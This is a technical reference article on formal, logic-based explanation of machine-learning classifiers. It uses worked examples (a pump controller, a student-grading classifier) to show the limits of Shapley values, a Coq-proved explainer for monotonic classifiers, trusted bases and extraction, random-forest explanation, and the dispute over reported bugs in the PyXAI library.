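# Formal verification of explanation methods and assurance of deployed AI systems

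## What an explanation tool computes and what a proof about it covers

Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence, a field of computer science, build tools to help people understand why a machine-learning model produced a given output. The most widely used tools estimate their answers from samples of the model's behaviour. Since about 2018, a smaller group of researchers has built tools that translate the model into logical formulas and derive from them an explanation that holds for every possible input. An explainer here means any program that takes a model and one of its decisions and explains that decision. A formal explainer also provides a mathematical guarantee for its explanation.

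The guarantee covers a definition and an algorithm. Hospitals and trains run a program that may contain mistakes and is part of a larger system. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what it should, can close part of the gap between the algorithm and the deployed system. A very small example shows which part.

### One decision, three inputs

Picture a controller that keeps a pump running as long as the pressure is normal. Two sensors, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each report 1 for normal and 0 for abnormal. A switch, $x_3$, selects the sensor to use: at 0 the output copies sensor 1, and at 1 it copies sensor 2. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the controller computes

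$$\kappa(x_1,x_2,x_3) = (\neg x_3 \wedge x_1) \vee (x_3 \wedge x_2)$$

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three inputs are now 1, the output is 1, and an engineer wants to know why.

Two heuristic tools dominate practice. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour near the input and reports the coefficients as the importance of each feature. SHAP estimates each feature's Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that divides the credit for a result among the players who produced it. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, worked out the exact Shapley values for this function and this input (the pump is only a way to picture it). Let $\phi(S)$ be the average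 output over all inputs that agree with the actual one on the features in $S$. The value of feature $i$ among $m$ features is then

$$\mathrm{Sv}(i)=\sum_{S\subseteq \mathcal{F}\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl(\phi(S\cup\{i\})-\phi(S)\bigr)$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of all features. Sensor 1 gets 0.125, sensor 2 gets 0.375, and the switch gets exactly 0.

The zero comes from two changes that cancel. With sensor 1 fixed at 1, the average output is 3/4, and fixing the switch as well lowers it to 1/2. With sensor 2 fixed at 1, the average is again 3/4, but fixing the switch raises it to 1. Both changes have weight 1/6, and the other two terms are zero. These values are exact, so better estimation would not change the result. An engineer who reads the zero as "the switch does not matter" would leave the switch out of any investigation, although it alone decides the output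 whenever the sensors disagree.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) mentions a heuristic explanation that fitted both an approved loan application and a declined one. Such an explanation does not account for the decision, and the formal definitions of an explanation rule it out.

A classifier is a function $\kappa$ that maps every point of a feature space $\mathbb{F}$, meaning every combination of feature values, to a class. An instance is a pair $(\mathbf{v},c)$ of one input $\mathbf{v}=(v_1,\dots,v_m)$ and its class $c=\kappa(\mathbf{v})$. For the pump, $\mathbf{v}=(1,1,1)$ and $c=1$. A set of features $\mathcal{X}$ is sufficient when

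$$\forall \mathbf{x}\in\mathbb{F}.\ \Bigl[\bigwedge_{i\in\mathcal{X}} x_i=v_i\Bigr]\rightarrow \kappa(\mathbf{x})=c$$

A set of features $\mathcal{X}$ is sufficient if every input that agrees with $\mathbf{v}$ on those features gets the same class as $\mathbf{v}$, whatever its other features are. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. It explains why the model predicted that class.

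A contrastive explanation answers "why not some other prediction?". It is a set $\mathcal{Y}$, again with no feature to spare, such that

$$\exists \mathbf{x}\in\mathbb{F}.\ \Bigl[\bigwedge_{i\notin\mathcal{Y}} x_i=v_i\Bigr]\wedge \kappa(\mathbf{x})\neq c$$

so that some change confined to the features in $\mathcal{Y}$ changes the class. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, describes these definitions as fairly common in the field. "Smallest" in both cases means smallest by inclusion. An instance can have one abductive explanation with two features and another with ten.

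The pump's explanations can be worked out by hand. If sensor 2 and the switch are fixed at 1, the only possible inputs are (0,1,1) and (1,1,1). Both give output 1, so {2,3} is sufficient. Sensor 2 alone is not sufficient, because (0,1,0) gives output 0, and neither is the switch alone, because (0,0,1) does too. {2,3} is therefore an abductive explanation. {1,2} is another, since the switch makes no difference when both sensors are at 1, but {1,3} fails on (1,0,1). Changing sensor 2 alone turns the output to 0, so {2} is a contrastive explanation. Changing only sensor 1 or only the switch leaves the output at 1, but changing both gives (0,1,0) and output 0, so {1,3} is also a contrastive explanation.

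The families of abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other. Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, and would stop doing so if any of its features were removed. The same holds with the roles exchanged. Researchers call this minimal hitting set duality, and explainers use it to list all the explanations of a decision.

A feature is relevant if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation. The switch is therefore relevant, yet its Shapley value is zero. Huang and Marques-Silva proved that functions with this defect exist for every odd number of features from three upwards, a result that *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) restates. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) show the opposite defect in a four-feature decision tree, where an irrelevant feature has a Shapley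 value of 0.17 and each of the three relevant ones has a value of about −0.12. They also checked all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four variables. In 11.9% of them, a relevant feature has the value zero for at least one input, and in 1.9%, an irrelevant feature ranks highest for at least one input. The second figure somewhat overstates the critics' case, because a function counts if it fails on a single input. When each input is counted separately, an irrelevant feature ranked highest in 1,664 of about a million cases, or roughly one in 630.

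Defenders of Shapley values can fairly reply that the axiom behind the method ensures a zero for any feature without influence, but does not ensure that a feature with a zero has no influence. The switch's zero is an accurate average of two opposite effects, and whether it misleads depends on how the reader interprets it. Even Marques-Silva, one of the method's sharpest critics, now attributes the problem to the particular game from which tools compute the values, and points to a newer game built on sufficient sets.

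Heuristics also do poorly in comparisons on trained models, though each comparison uses the formal definition itself as the standard. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) reports that most heuristic explanations are incorrect over the complete input space, which it describes as unsurprising because the heuristics aim only at the neighbourhood of one input. In *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), which studied control agents, LIME and SHAP each selected as many features as the formal explanation contained. Few of the selections were valid, and the valid share fell as the sequence of actions grew longer. *Extending XReason* (2025) measured the overlap between heuristic and formal rankings, on a scale where 1 means identical, and found 0.39 for SHAP and 0.37 for LIME. That last comparison is rather harsh because the formal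 ranking has only two ranks, in the explanation or out of it, so any tool that ranks features more finely will disagree with it to some extent.

### Freeing one feature at a time

The usual algorithm for computing an abductive explanation starts with every feature fixed at its value in $\mathbf{v}$. It goes through the features in some order and, for each one, checks whether there is an input that agrees with $\mathbf{v}$ on the other features still fixed but gets a different class. If no such input exists, the algorithm frees the feature permanently; otherwise it keeps the feature fixed. The features still fixed at the end form the explanation.

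For the pump, in the order 1, 2, 3:

- Free sensor 1. The inputs left are (0,1,1) and (1,1,1), both with output 1, so sensor 1 stays free.
- Free sensor 2 as well. The input (0,0,1) gives 0, so sensor 2 goes back to fixed.
- Free the switch. The input (0,1,0) gives 0, so the switch goes back to fixed.

The result is {2,3}. Starting with the switch would have given {1,2}. Both are correct, and the order of the features, which may just be the column order in a file, determines which one the user sees.

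One pass is enough because adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so a feature that was needed when many others were fixed is still needed when fewer are. The same loop finds a contrastive explanation if each step instead checks whether the class can still change when only the remaining features are free.

With three features a person can list the inputs. With a hundred binary features there are about $10^{30}$, so the tool passes each question to a solver, a program that either finds a solution to a set of logical or arithmetical constraints or proves that there is none. The explainer needs one solver call per feature, but the time per call varies greatly with the type of model. Calls are fast for a decision tree, and the explanation can be useful even though a person can read the tree. In the 2022 survey, Marques-Silva gives a tree for tic-tac-toe positions in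 which the path to one decision tests five features, although two of them are sufficient. For a random forest, a collection of trees that vote, merely deciding whether any input gets a given class is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take exponential time in the worst case, though solvers often succeed in practice. Neural networks are harder. In 2026 Marques-Silva saw no observable improvement since 2019 in computing explanations over their whole input space, and much recent work produces explanations that hold only within some distance of the input.

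### Proving the program, checking the answer, testing

A user who receives the explanation {2,3} must either take it on trust or find a reason to believe it. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) calls for rigorous definitions, rigorous computation and certification of the results. Certification is the newest part of the field. There are three ways to certify a result, and each fails differently.

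Researchers can prove an explainer program correct against a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. For an explainer, the specification would state that the returned set of features satisfies the sufficiency formula and that removing any feature from the set would break this. People usually write the proof in a proof assistant, software such as Coq (now called Rocq), Isabelle, Lean or Imandra that checks every step. A single proof covers every model of the stated kind and every input, and researchers have produced one in Coq for an explainer. Writing such a proof is slow, and a programmer who later speeds up the code has to repair the proof as well.

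Alternatively, the explainer can stay unproved and output a certificate with each answer, which is evidence that a separate, simpler program can check. For an abductive explanation, it is easier to certify that no feature is redundant than that the features are sufficient. Two inputs, (0,0,1) and (0,1,0), are enough to show that {2,3} has no redundant feature, and anyone can run them through the classifier. Sufficiency is a claim about all inputs, so no single input can establish it. The certificate has to be the solver's proof that no counterexample exists, written out so that a checker can replay it, and for a large model that proof may be very long. A certificate protects only against an error in the answer it accompanies, and it does not help when the explainer returns no answer. If the formulas misrepresent the model, the checker will still accept a valid proof about the formulas, even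 though they do not describe the model.

Testing takes the least effort of the three, and it is stronger for explainers than usual because a tester doesn't need to know the right explanation in advance. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* describes how a single solver call checks whether a given set is sufficient and, if it isn't, returns a counterexample. Testers can run this check on thousands of decisions, but the results cover only those decisions. Testing still finds bugs. Marques-Silva writes that the guarantees "only matter if the implemented explainers can be validated for bugs", and cites work that reports bugs in a publicly available formal explainer.

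Whichever way the developers choose, the proof depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to hold of the running system but is not itself proved. For a program proved in a proof assistant, the base typically includes the proof assistant's core checker, the compiler, the operating system, the processor, and the code that reads the model from a file. It always includes the specification, because a proof can't show that someone wrote down the right requirement. Certificates shrink the base because developers have to trust only a small checker instead of the solver. A test that relies on a solver adds that solver back to the base.

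### Six claims between a definition and a safe system

Six things must be true before the pump's operator can reasonably rely on explanations to decide when to intervene.

1. The definition of explanation suits the user's question.
2. The algorithm meets the definition.
3. The running program implements the algorithm.
4. The model analysed is the model in service, with the same weights, input processing and arithmetic.
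5. People draw the right conclusion from the explanation.
6. The system is acceptably safe as a result.

Claims 2 and 3 are mathematical statements, or close enough that they can be proved. Claim 4 can be proved in part. The others depend on people and the world, and the evidence for them is more like an experiment or an engineering judgement than a theorem.

For claim 1, the formulas above range over every point of the feature space, including combinations that never occur. If both sensors measure the same pressure and always agree, only four of the eight inputs are possible. Over those four, {1} and {2} are each an abductive explanation, and the switch is irrelevant. These answers and the earlier ones are equally correct, but they answer different questions, and the operator cannot use a proof about the explainer to decide which question to ask. The choice matters in practice. *Eliminating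 The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) reports much higher measured correctness for LIME, SHAP and a third heuristic called Anchor once background knowledge excluded some inputs, because many of the counterexamples against them were among those inputs. But such knowledge can stop being true. The operator presumably most wants an explanation when a sensor breaks, but the sensors then disagree and {1} is no longer sufficient.

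An algorithm can be wrong even when the definition it implements is right. A plausible mistake is to test each feature with all the others fixed, instead of only those not yet discarded. For the pump, freeing sensor 1 alone is harmless, and so is freeing the switch alone. Both test results are correct, but the faulty algorithm then discards both features and returns {2}, which the input (0,1,0) shows is not sufficient.

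The gap between claims 2 and 3 is ordinary programming. For instance, a solver may run out of time. If the code treats "no counterexample found before the deadline" as "no counterexample exists", it will free features that it should keep, even though the published algorithm and its proof on paper are correct. A machine-checked proof of the code can rule out this error, provided the specification includes a timeout as the solver's third possible result and the proof covers the code that handles it.

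Claim 4 is about the installed system, which the explainer never examines. Suppose an electrician wires the switch the other way round, so that 1 now selects sensor 1. The explainer still analyses the old function and returns {2,3}. That explanation is false for the installed pump, because setting sensor 1 to 0 now stops the pump even if sensor 2 and the switch stay the same. The same mistake is harder to see when a model is retrained but the explainer keeps the old weights, when the live system rescales an input and the explainer doesn't, or when the device rounds arithmetic differently from the proof, which may not round at all.

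The statement that {2,3} is sufficient is weaker than it may look. An operator could easily conclude that sensor 1 plays no part in the decision, although {1,2} is an equally valid explanation that happened not to be shown. The operator might also read {2,3} as a list of things to change, which is what a contrastive explanation provides. Here, changing the switch alone would have no effect. Finding out how often people make these mistakes would require observing them.

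Claim 6 is another kind of claim, one that engineers argue for in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) explain how to build a safety case for vehicles with learned components. They start with a safety target for the whole vehicle and break it down into requirements on each part, using hazard analysis and fault trees, which trace an accident back to the component failures that could combine to cause it. For a classifier, the requirement is a limit on the probability that it misclassifies an input drawn at random from the operational profile, the distribution of inputs that the system will meet in service. They accept a probability above zero because every practical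 application tolerates some risk and they consider perfect robustness neither necessary nor realistically achievable.

An abductive explanation contains no probabilities. The sufficiency formula gives the same weight to an input that arrives every second as to one that will never arrive, so a proof of it can support one branch of such a safety case but cannot supply the number the case needs. A decision can also be wrong when its explanation is true. If dirt blocks both sensors and each reports 1 while the pressure climbs, the explainer returns {2,3} and the pump keeps running, even though claims 1 to 5 may all hold.

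Safety does not always depend on the explainer, either. A pump with a mechanical relief valve may be acceptably safe with a faulty explainer, or with none. Claims 1 to 5 bear on safety only where the safety case relies on somebody acting on an explanation. In those cases, the argument needs evidence for all five, because a failure in any one can give the person who has to act a wrong reason.

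## An explainer proved correct in Coq

In *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI*, Hurault and Marques-Silva (2023) used the proof assistant Coq to write a machine-checked proof for one explainer. It covers claim 2, that the algorithm meets the definition, and much of claim 3, that the program implements the algorithm. They were worried that tools for verifying AI systems are themselves complex and therefore prone to errors. The proof applies to monotonic classifiers, a family for which explanations are unusually easy to compute.

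A classifier is monotonic when raising a feature never lowers the predicted class. The classes need an order for this to make sense, such as grades from F up to A, or "refused" below "approved" for a loan. Write $\mathbf{x}\le\mathbf{y}$ when no feature of $\mathbf{x}$ is higher than the same feature of $\mathbf{y}$. The requirement is then

$$\forall \mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}\in\mathbb{F}.\ \ \mathbf{x}\le\mathbf{y}\ \rightarrow\ \kappa(\mathbf{x})\le\kappa(\mathbf{y})$$

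Many classification tasks call for this property. For instance, a bank may want to be sure that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal.

### Two runs of the classifier per feature

The general procedure frees one feature at a time and uses a solver to check whether the class can now change. For a monotonic classifier, running the classifier twice can replace the solver. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) presented the algorithm that Hurault and Marques-Silva later proved correct.

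The algorithm keeps two inputs, a lower vector $\mathbf{v}^L$ and an upper vector $\mathbf{v}^U$, which both start equal to the instance $\mathbf{v}$. To free a feature, it sets the feature to its lowest possible value in $\mathbf{v}^L$ and to its highest possible value in $\mathbf{v}^U$, then runs the classifier on both. If the two classes are the same, the feature stays free. If they differ, the algorithm restores the original value in both vectors, and the feature becomes part of the explanation.

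Two runs are enough because every input that agrees with $\mathbf{v}$ on the fixed features lies between the two vectors. Its class must then lie between their classes, so if those are equal, the input has that same class.

The worked example in the 2021 paper, which Marques-Silva used again in the 2022 survey, is a classifier that grades students. It takes four marks from 0 to 10, for quizzes ($Q$), an exam ($X$), homework ($H$) and a project ($R$), and computes a score

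$$S=\max(0.3\,Q+0.6\,X+0.1\,H,\ R)$$

A score of at least 9 earns an A, and lower scores earn lower grades. One student has 10 for the quizzes, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 0 for the project. The score is 9.5, so the grade is an A. The algorithm explains it as follows, with the marks in the order $(Q,X,H,R)$:

| Feature freed | Lower vector | Score | Upper vector | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
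| Quizzes | (0,10,5,0) | 6.5 | (10,10,5,0) | 9.5 | grades differ, fix again |
| Exam | (10,0,5,0) | 3.5 | (10,10,5,0) | 9.5 | grades differ, fix again |
| Homework | (10,10,0,0) | 9 | (10,10,10,0) | 10 | both A, leave free |
| Project | (10,10,0,0) | 9 | (10,10,10,10) | 10 | both A, leave free |

The explanation is {quizzes, exam}. With those two marks, the student gets an A whatever the other marks are. A homework mark of 0 lowers the score to exactly 9, which is still an A, but if the boundary for an A were slightly higher, the explanation would also include homework.

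To find a contrastive explanation, the algorithm runs the procedure in the opposite direction. All four marks start free, so the lower vector is all zeros and the upper vector all tens. The algorithm then tries to fix each mark in turn at the student's value. With the quizzes fixed at 10, the two vectors still give different grades (scores 3 and 10), so the quizzes stay fixed. Fixing the exam at 10 as well would give an A for both vectors, so the algorithm frees the exam again. Homework and project can both be fixed. The resulting explanation is {exam}, which means that changing the exam mark alone could have changed the student's grade from an A.

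Explaining the grade of A took eight runs of the classifier, whereas checking every combination of whole-number marks would take 14,641. Explaining a prediction from a classifier with 100 features takes 200 runs. The time needed for an explanation grows only polynomially with the number of features and the classifier's running time.

The method also helps support claim 4, that the model analysed is the model in service. The algorithm does not inspect the classifier's internals, so nobody has to translate the model into formulas. It can call the same program that makes the live decisions, with the same weights and rounding. Explainers that analyse a translation of the model depend on that translation being correct.

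### What the proof establishes

Hurault and Marques-Silva used Coq to prove the algorithms for monotonic classifiers correct. They then proved that the same algorithms also work for a larger family, which they call stable classifiers. They extracted a program from the proofs and used it to compute explanations, and they report that the experiments show the approach scales. There is good reason to expect this, because the algorithms run the classifier only a small number of times, and those runs take most of the time and need not be slower in proved code than in unproved code.

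A short pencil-and-paper argument shows that the returned set is sufficient and has no redundant feature. It also shows where the monotonicity assumption is used.

The proof of sufficiency depends on the classifier being monotonic. After every step the lower and upper vectors have the same class, and only monotonicity guarantees that every input between them has that class too. Proving that no kept feature can be left out doesn't require monotonicity. When the algorithm keeps a feature, it has just found two inputs with different classes, so at least one of them has a class other than $c$. That input is a counterexample to leaving the feature out, and it remains valid to the end because later steps free more features and fix none that were free.

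If the classifier turns out not to be monotonic, the explanation can err only by leaving out features that matter; no feature it contains could simply be dropped. Omissions are the worse kind of error for someone who has to act on the explanation, because a missing feature looks exactly like an irrelevant one. Contrastive explanations have less serious errors. As long as the algorithm starts from two vectors with different classes, the change it reports is always possible, though the set may contain features that did not need to change.

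The sufficiency argument uses the order of the classes only to conclude that equal classes at the ends force the same class in between. Any classifier with the following property would do:

$$\mathbf{x}\le\mathbf{y}\le\mathbf{z}\ \wedge\ \kappa(\mathbf{x})=\kappa(\mathbf{z})\ \rightarrow\ \kappa(\mathbf{y})=\kappa(\mathbf{x})$$

"Stable" presumably refers to this property or something close to it. For example, a hospital might assign patients by age to a children's, general or geriatric ward. No ward ranks above another, but each covers an unbroken range of ages, so the algorithm works without anyone choosing an order for the wards. Some classifiers with several features also have the property, even though no ordering of their classes would make them monotonic.

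### False explanations from a correct proof

For example, a classifier could have a single feature that ranges from 0 to 10, and assign class 1 to the values 0 and 10 but class 0 to the value 5. An alarm that sounds when a patient's temperature is too low or too high behaves this way. The instance to explain is the value 0, which has class 1.

The algorithm frees the only feature, which makes the lower vector 0 and the upper vector 10. Both have class 1, so the feature stays free and the explanation is the empty set. An empty explanation means that the classifier gives class 1 to every input, which is false because it gives class 0 to 5.

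The program did what the proof requires, but the theorem guarantees that the returned set is an abductive explanation only when the classifier is monotonic. This classifier is not monotonic, so the theorem does not show whether the answer is correct. A user who sees only "proved correct in Coq" has no way to notice that the guarantee does not apply.

A program could detect some of these cases with little extra computation by also comparing the classes at both ends with the prediction. If the instance were 5 instead, both ends would have class 1 but the prediction would be 0, so the program could stop with an error. For the instance 0, the comparison would not reveal the problem.

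The pump controller from the previous section is not monotonic either, because turning the switch from 0 to 1 can raise the output or lower it, depending on the sensors. If the algorithm takes its features in the order sensor 1, sensor 2, switch, it returns {2,3} for the input (1,1,1), which happens to be right. If it starts with the switch, the following happens:

- Free the switch. The vectors are (1,1,0) and (1,1,1), both with output 1, so the switch stays free.
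- Free sensor 1. The vectors are (0,1,0), with output 0, and (1,1,1), with output 1, so sensor 1 goes back to fixed.
- Free sensor 2. The vectors are (1,0,0) and (1,1,1), both with output 1, so sensor 2 stays free.

The result is {1}, and the input (1,0,1) shows that it is not sufficient. Whether the program explains this decision correctly therefore depends on the order of the columns, and a test that used only the first order would have missed the fault.

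Even a model that respects every sensible rule can break the assumption if somebody encodes a feature in the wrong direction. For example, a lender might approve a loan whenever income is at least as high as debt, each on a scale from 0 to 10, so that raising income or lowering debt never hurts an applicant. An applicant with no income and no debt is approved. When the algorithm frees income, both vectors it tests are approved because debt is still 0. Freeing debt as well gives the vectors (0,0) and (10,10), which are also approved, so the explanation comes out empty. This is wrong, because an applicant with no income and a debt of 10 is refused. Replacing debt with 10 minus debt fixes the error by making higher values better for both features. The algorithm then returns {debt}, which is correct because anyone without debt is approved. The proof does not establish the right direction for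 each feature, so somebody has to know it.

### Who checks that a model is monotonic

The algorithm cannot check that the model is monotonic, because it evaluates the model on only a couple of inputs per feature, and a single exception anywhere in the feature space breaks monotonicity. Whoever trains or installs the model has to check this instead, and there are several ways to do it.

The most convenient way to ensure monotonicity is to train a model that is monotonic by construction. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* cites extensive work on learning such models. Simple examples are the grading formula above and a classifier that adds up features with positive weights and compares the total with a threshold. The assurance then depends on the training software and on nobody altering the model afterwards.

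A program can also check a finished model, which isn't hard for a decision tree. Each leaf covers a region of the feature space, and the tree breaks the rule only if some point in a higher-class leaf's region lies below some point in a lower-class leaf's region. With some care at the boundaries, the program can test two leaves by comparing the lowest corner of the higher-class region with the highest corner of the lower-class one. A tree with 100 leaves has 9,900 ordered pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly. Neural networks and models that combine many trees need more computationally demanding methods.

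Researchers close to the Coq explainer have taken up this problem. *Formally Certified Reasoning in Machine Learning*, the page of ForML, a French research project that Hurault leads, lists two talks by Antoine Miné on verifying stability, one about classifiers in general and one about decision trees. The first talk used abstract interpretation, which runs a program on whole sets of values at once and computes a range certain to contain every possible result. A positive answer from such a tool is reliable if the tool itself is correct, but a negative answer may only mean that the computed range was too wide.

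Testing is the weakest option for establishing monotonicity, but it's a good way to catch individual false explanations. A tester can draw random values for the free features and run the classifier. For the temperature alarm, a few draws between 0 and 10 would probably land in the normal range and show that the empty explanation is false.

A check on the model must be repeated after every retraining, whereas the Coq proof carries over unchanged. In a hospital or bank that updates its model every month, the repeated check would be the main concern in the argument, and the proof would need the least attention. The checking program also becomes part of the trusted base unless someone proves it correct too.

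### From the proof to a program that runs

In Coq, a developer writes the algorithm as a function in Coq's own language and proves theorems about that function. Extraction then translates the function into an ordinary program in another language, discarding the parts that exist only for the proof. According to the Coq manual's *Chapter 21 Extraction of programs in Objective Caml and Haskell*, the default target is OCaml, with Haskell and Scheme as alternatives, and developers can set options for inlining and optimising the result.

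Extraction avoids a common source of error, since nobody has to retype a proved algorithm by hand in another language. But the theorem is about the function before it is translated, and Coq's standard extraction command has no machine-checked proof of its own. Researchers published a proved extractor to OCaml in 2024, a year after the explainer. Anyone who relies on code from the standard command is trusting both that command and the OCaml compiler, which is also ordinary software. Many people have used both for a long time, and experience suggests that an error in them is much less likely than an error in a new explainer, but the theorem does not rule one out.

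A proof for a whole family of classifiers must take the classifier as a parameter, along with the assumption that it is monotonic. Extraction removes this assumption because it is a logical statement with nothing to compute. The resulting OCaml program therefore accepts any function of the right type. It will run on the temperature alarm without a warning, even though Coq would reject any attempt to apply the theorem to that classifier.

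In the proof, the classifier is also a mathematical function, so it always gives an answer and always gives the same answer for the same input. A deployed classifier may be a service on another computer, which can time out. Somebody can also install a new version between the run on the lower vector and the run on the upper one, and the explainer would then be comparing two different models. A developer can write code around the proved core to keep the version fixed and handle timeouts, but the theorem doesn't cover that code or the code that reads each feature's minimum and maximum from a file. If the file gives 10 as the highest project mark and teachers sometimes award 12, the explanation holds only for marks up to 10.

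### Listing every explanation

A complete list of explanations would keep the pump's operator from dismissing sensor 1 after seeing only {2,3}. *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations* (Contet, Defourné and Hurault, 2025) extends the certified work to listing explanations, again for monotonic classifiers, and the code is public.

The 2021 paper had already described a way to make such a list with a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Each feature $i$ has a variable $u_i$ that is true when the feature is free. The solver finds a combination of free and fixed features, and the explainer builds the lower and upper vectors for it. If both vectors have the same class, the fixed features contain an abductive explanation; otherwise, the free features contain a contrastive one. The explainer extracts this explanation with the procedure above,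 then adds a condition to the formula that prevents the search from finding it again. When no combination satisfies all the conditions, the list is complete.

For the student with the A, the search could go like this:

1. The solver proposes fixing everything. The explainer finds the abductive explanation {quizzes, exam} and adds the condition $u_Q\vee u_X$, so at least one of the two must be free from now on.
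2. The solver proposes freeing the quizzes. The classes differ, the explainer finds the contrastive explanation {quizzes}, and it adds $\neg u_Q$.
3. The solver proposes freeing the exam. The explainer finds the contrastive explanation {exam} and adds $\neg u_X$.
4. The three conditions contradict each other, and the search ends.

There are three explanations in all, so homework and project are irrelevant to this student's grade.

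A program that lists all explanations needs a stronger specification than one that finds a single explanation. The specification must require both that everything on the list is an explanation and that none is missing, since a program that printed one correct explanation and stopped would meet the first requirement. In the search above, completeness depends on the solver's last answer, that no combination is left. If that answer is wrong, every explanation on the list is still correct but the list is too short, and the user may again mistake a relevant feature for an irrelevant one. Proving completeness means using a solver that has been proved correct, having the solver write out its reasoning for a separate checker, or accepting the solver as part of the trusted base.

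A complete list of explanations can also be very long. Suppose a classifier has 20 yes-or-no features and gives class 1 when at least ten of them are 1. If all 20 are 1, every set of ten features is an abductive explanation, and there are 184,756 such sets, too many for an operator to read. The complete list may also be hard to compute, even though a single explanation is easy to compute. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* shows that deciding whether a monotonic classifier has more than a given number of explanations is NP-complete.

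### Random forests

In 2024 Marques-Silva still described certified explanation as initial work on monotonic classifiers, and left explainers for other kinds of query to future research. Random forests are the obvious next candidate. They are widely used but not monotonic in general, so the two-run test cannot be used for them.

Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, use a small random forest that predicts whether a patient has heart disease. The patient has blocked arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and a weight of 70. Two of the three trees vote yes, so the forest predicts yes. The abductive explanation is {blocked arteries, chest pain}, and changing blocked arteries alone would change the prediction to no.

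With three trees, this can be worked out by hand. They proved that, in general, deciding whether a given set of features is an abductive explanation of a forest's prediction is $D^P$-complete. A $D^P$ problem combines an NP question, where short evidence can confirm a yes, with a coNP question, where short evidence can confirm a no. Here the NP question is whether the set has no redundant feature, and the coNP question is whether it is sufficient, which is why the first is easier to certify.

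To show that the problem is this hard, Izza and Marques-Silva start from another problem known to be $D^P$-complete. The problem is to decide whether a given set of conditions is a smallest one that makes a formula true, where the formula has the form "$t_1$ or $t_2$ or … or $t_n$" and each $t_i$ is a list of conditions that must all hold. They turn the formula into a forest by making one tree for each $t_i$ that votes yes exactly when all its conditions hold, then adding $n-1$ trees that always vote yes. The forest has $2n-1$ trees, so yes needs $n$ votes to win, and it gets them exactly when at least one $t_i$ is true. A fast method for checking explanations of forests would therefore also solve the formula problem fast, which most computer scientists consider impossible. A single decision tree can be explained in polynomial time, so the difficulty comes from combining the trees' votes.

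Worst-case results like this are a poor guide to the forests people actually train. Izza and Marques-Silva translated forests into logical formulas for a SAT solver and computed explanations for forests of realistic size, most often in a fraction of a second. On average this was more than ten times faster than the heuristic tool Anchor. An explainer for forests is therefore practical, but proving it correct is much more work than for monotonic classifiers, because the proof has to cover the translation of the trees and the vote into formulas, and trust in the solver has to be justified.

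The translation also raises claim 4 again. The explainer analyzes a mathematical model of a forest with a fixed voting rule. For simplicity, Izza and Marques-Silva break ties by choosing the alphabetically first class. Some software libraries average the probabilities that the trees assign to each class instead of counting votes. An explainer proved correct for majority votes could give false explanations of a forest that averages probabilities.

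*Formally Certified Random Forest Explainer*, by the developer rozlynd, describes a program that follows Marques-Silva's definitions of abductive and contrastive explanations, with an algorithm proved correct in Coq and then extracted to OCaml. Rozlynd calls it a work in progress, and the extracted program so far only computes the prediction of a forest written into its source code, without explaining it. Defourné has also given talks on explaining random forests at ForML's meetings. ForML plans for its explanation programs either to be proved correct or to generate a certificate with each answer. For forests, generating certificates looks easier, at least for the solver's part of the work, since SAT solvers can already write out proofs that a much smaller program can check.

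## The dispute over errors in PyXAI

The Coq explainer cannot handle random forests, but PyXAI, a public Python library, can. It computes formal explanations for decision trees, random forests and boosted trees, which are sequences of small trees whose scores add up to a decision. Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues presented it in *PyXAI*, a 2024 conference paper, as a tool for high-risk applications and for users who are not machine-learning specialists. Its home page describes the explanations as "correct", meaning that they reflect the exact behaviour of the model. In *PyXAI*, a talk given in April 2026, Audemard, Marquis and colleagues say they have tested it on electricity price forecasting, care in retirement homes and anomalies in a hydroelectric generator. Other researchers use PyXAI as a baseline for their own tools, as *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming*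 (2026) does.

In November 2025, Huang, Izza and colleagues published *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers*, which tested PyXAI and reported many errors. Marques-Silva is one of its four authors, three of whom had worked on XReason, another explainer for boosted trees. PyXAI's developers responded on their website in *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*. They admitted one bug and fixed it. They attributed most of the other reported errors to the paper's definition of an explanation, which differs from PyXAI's.

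### False explanations and redundant ones

The study used the definitions at the start of this reference, in which an explanation is a set of features. According to the developers' reply, the study's results tables separate abductive explanations that are not sufficient from those that are sufficient but not minimal. The corresponding faults in contrastive explanations are sets of features that cannot change the prediction and sets that can change it but are larger than necessary.

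An insufficient explanation is false, and a doctor who relies on it may believe that two test results settle a diagnosis when a third could overturn it. A redundant explanation is true but longer than necessary, so it may draw attention to a feature that does not matter.

A tester can check sufficiency with one solver call. To check minimality, the tester frees one feature of the explanation at a time and calls the solver again for each. If the remaining features are still sufficient, the freed feature was unnecessary.

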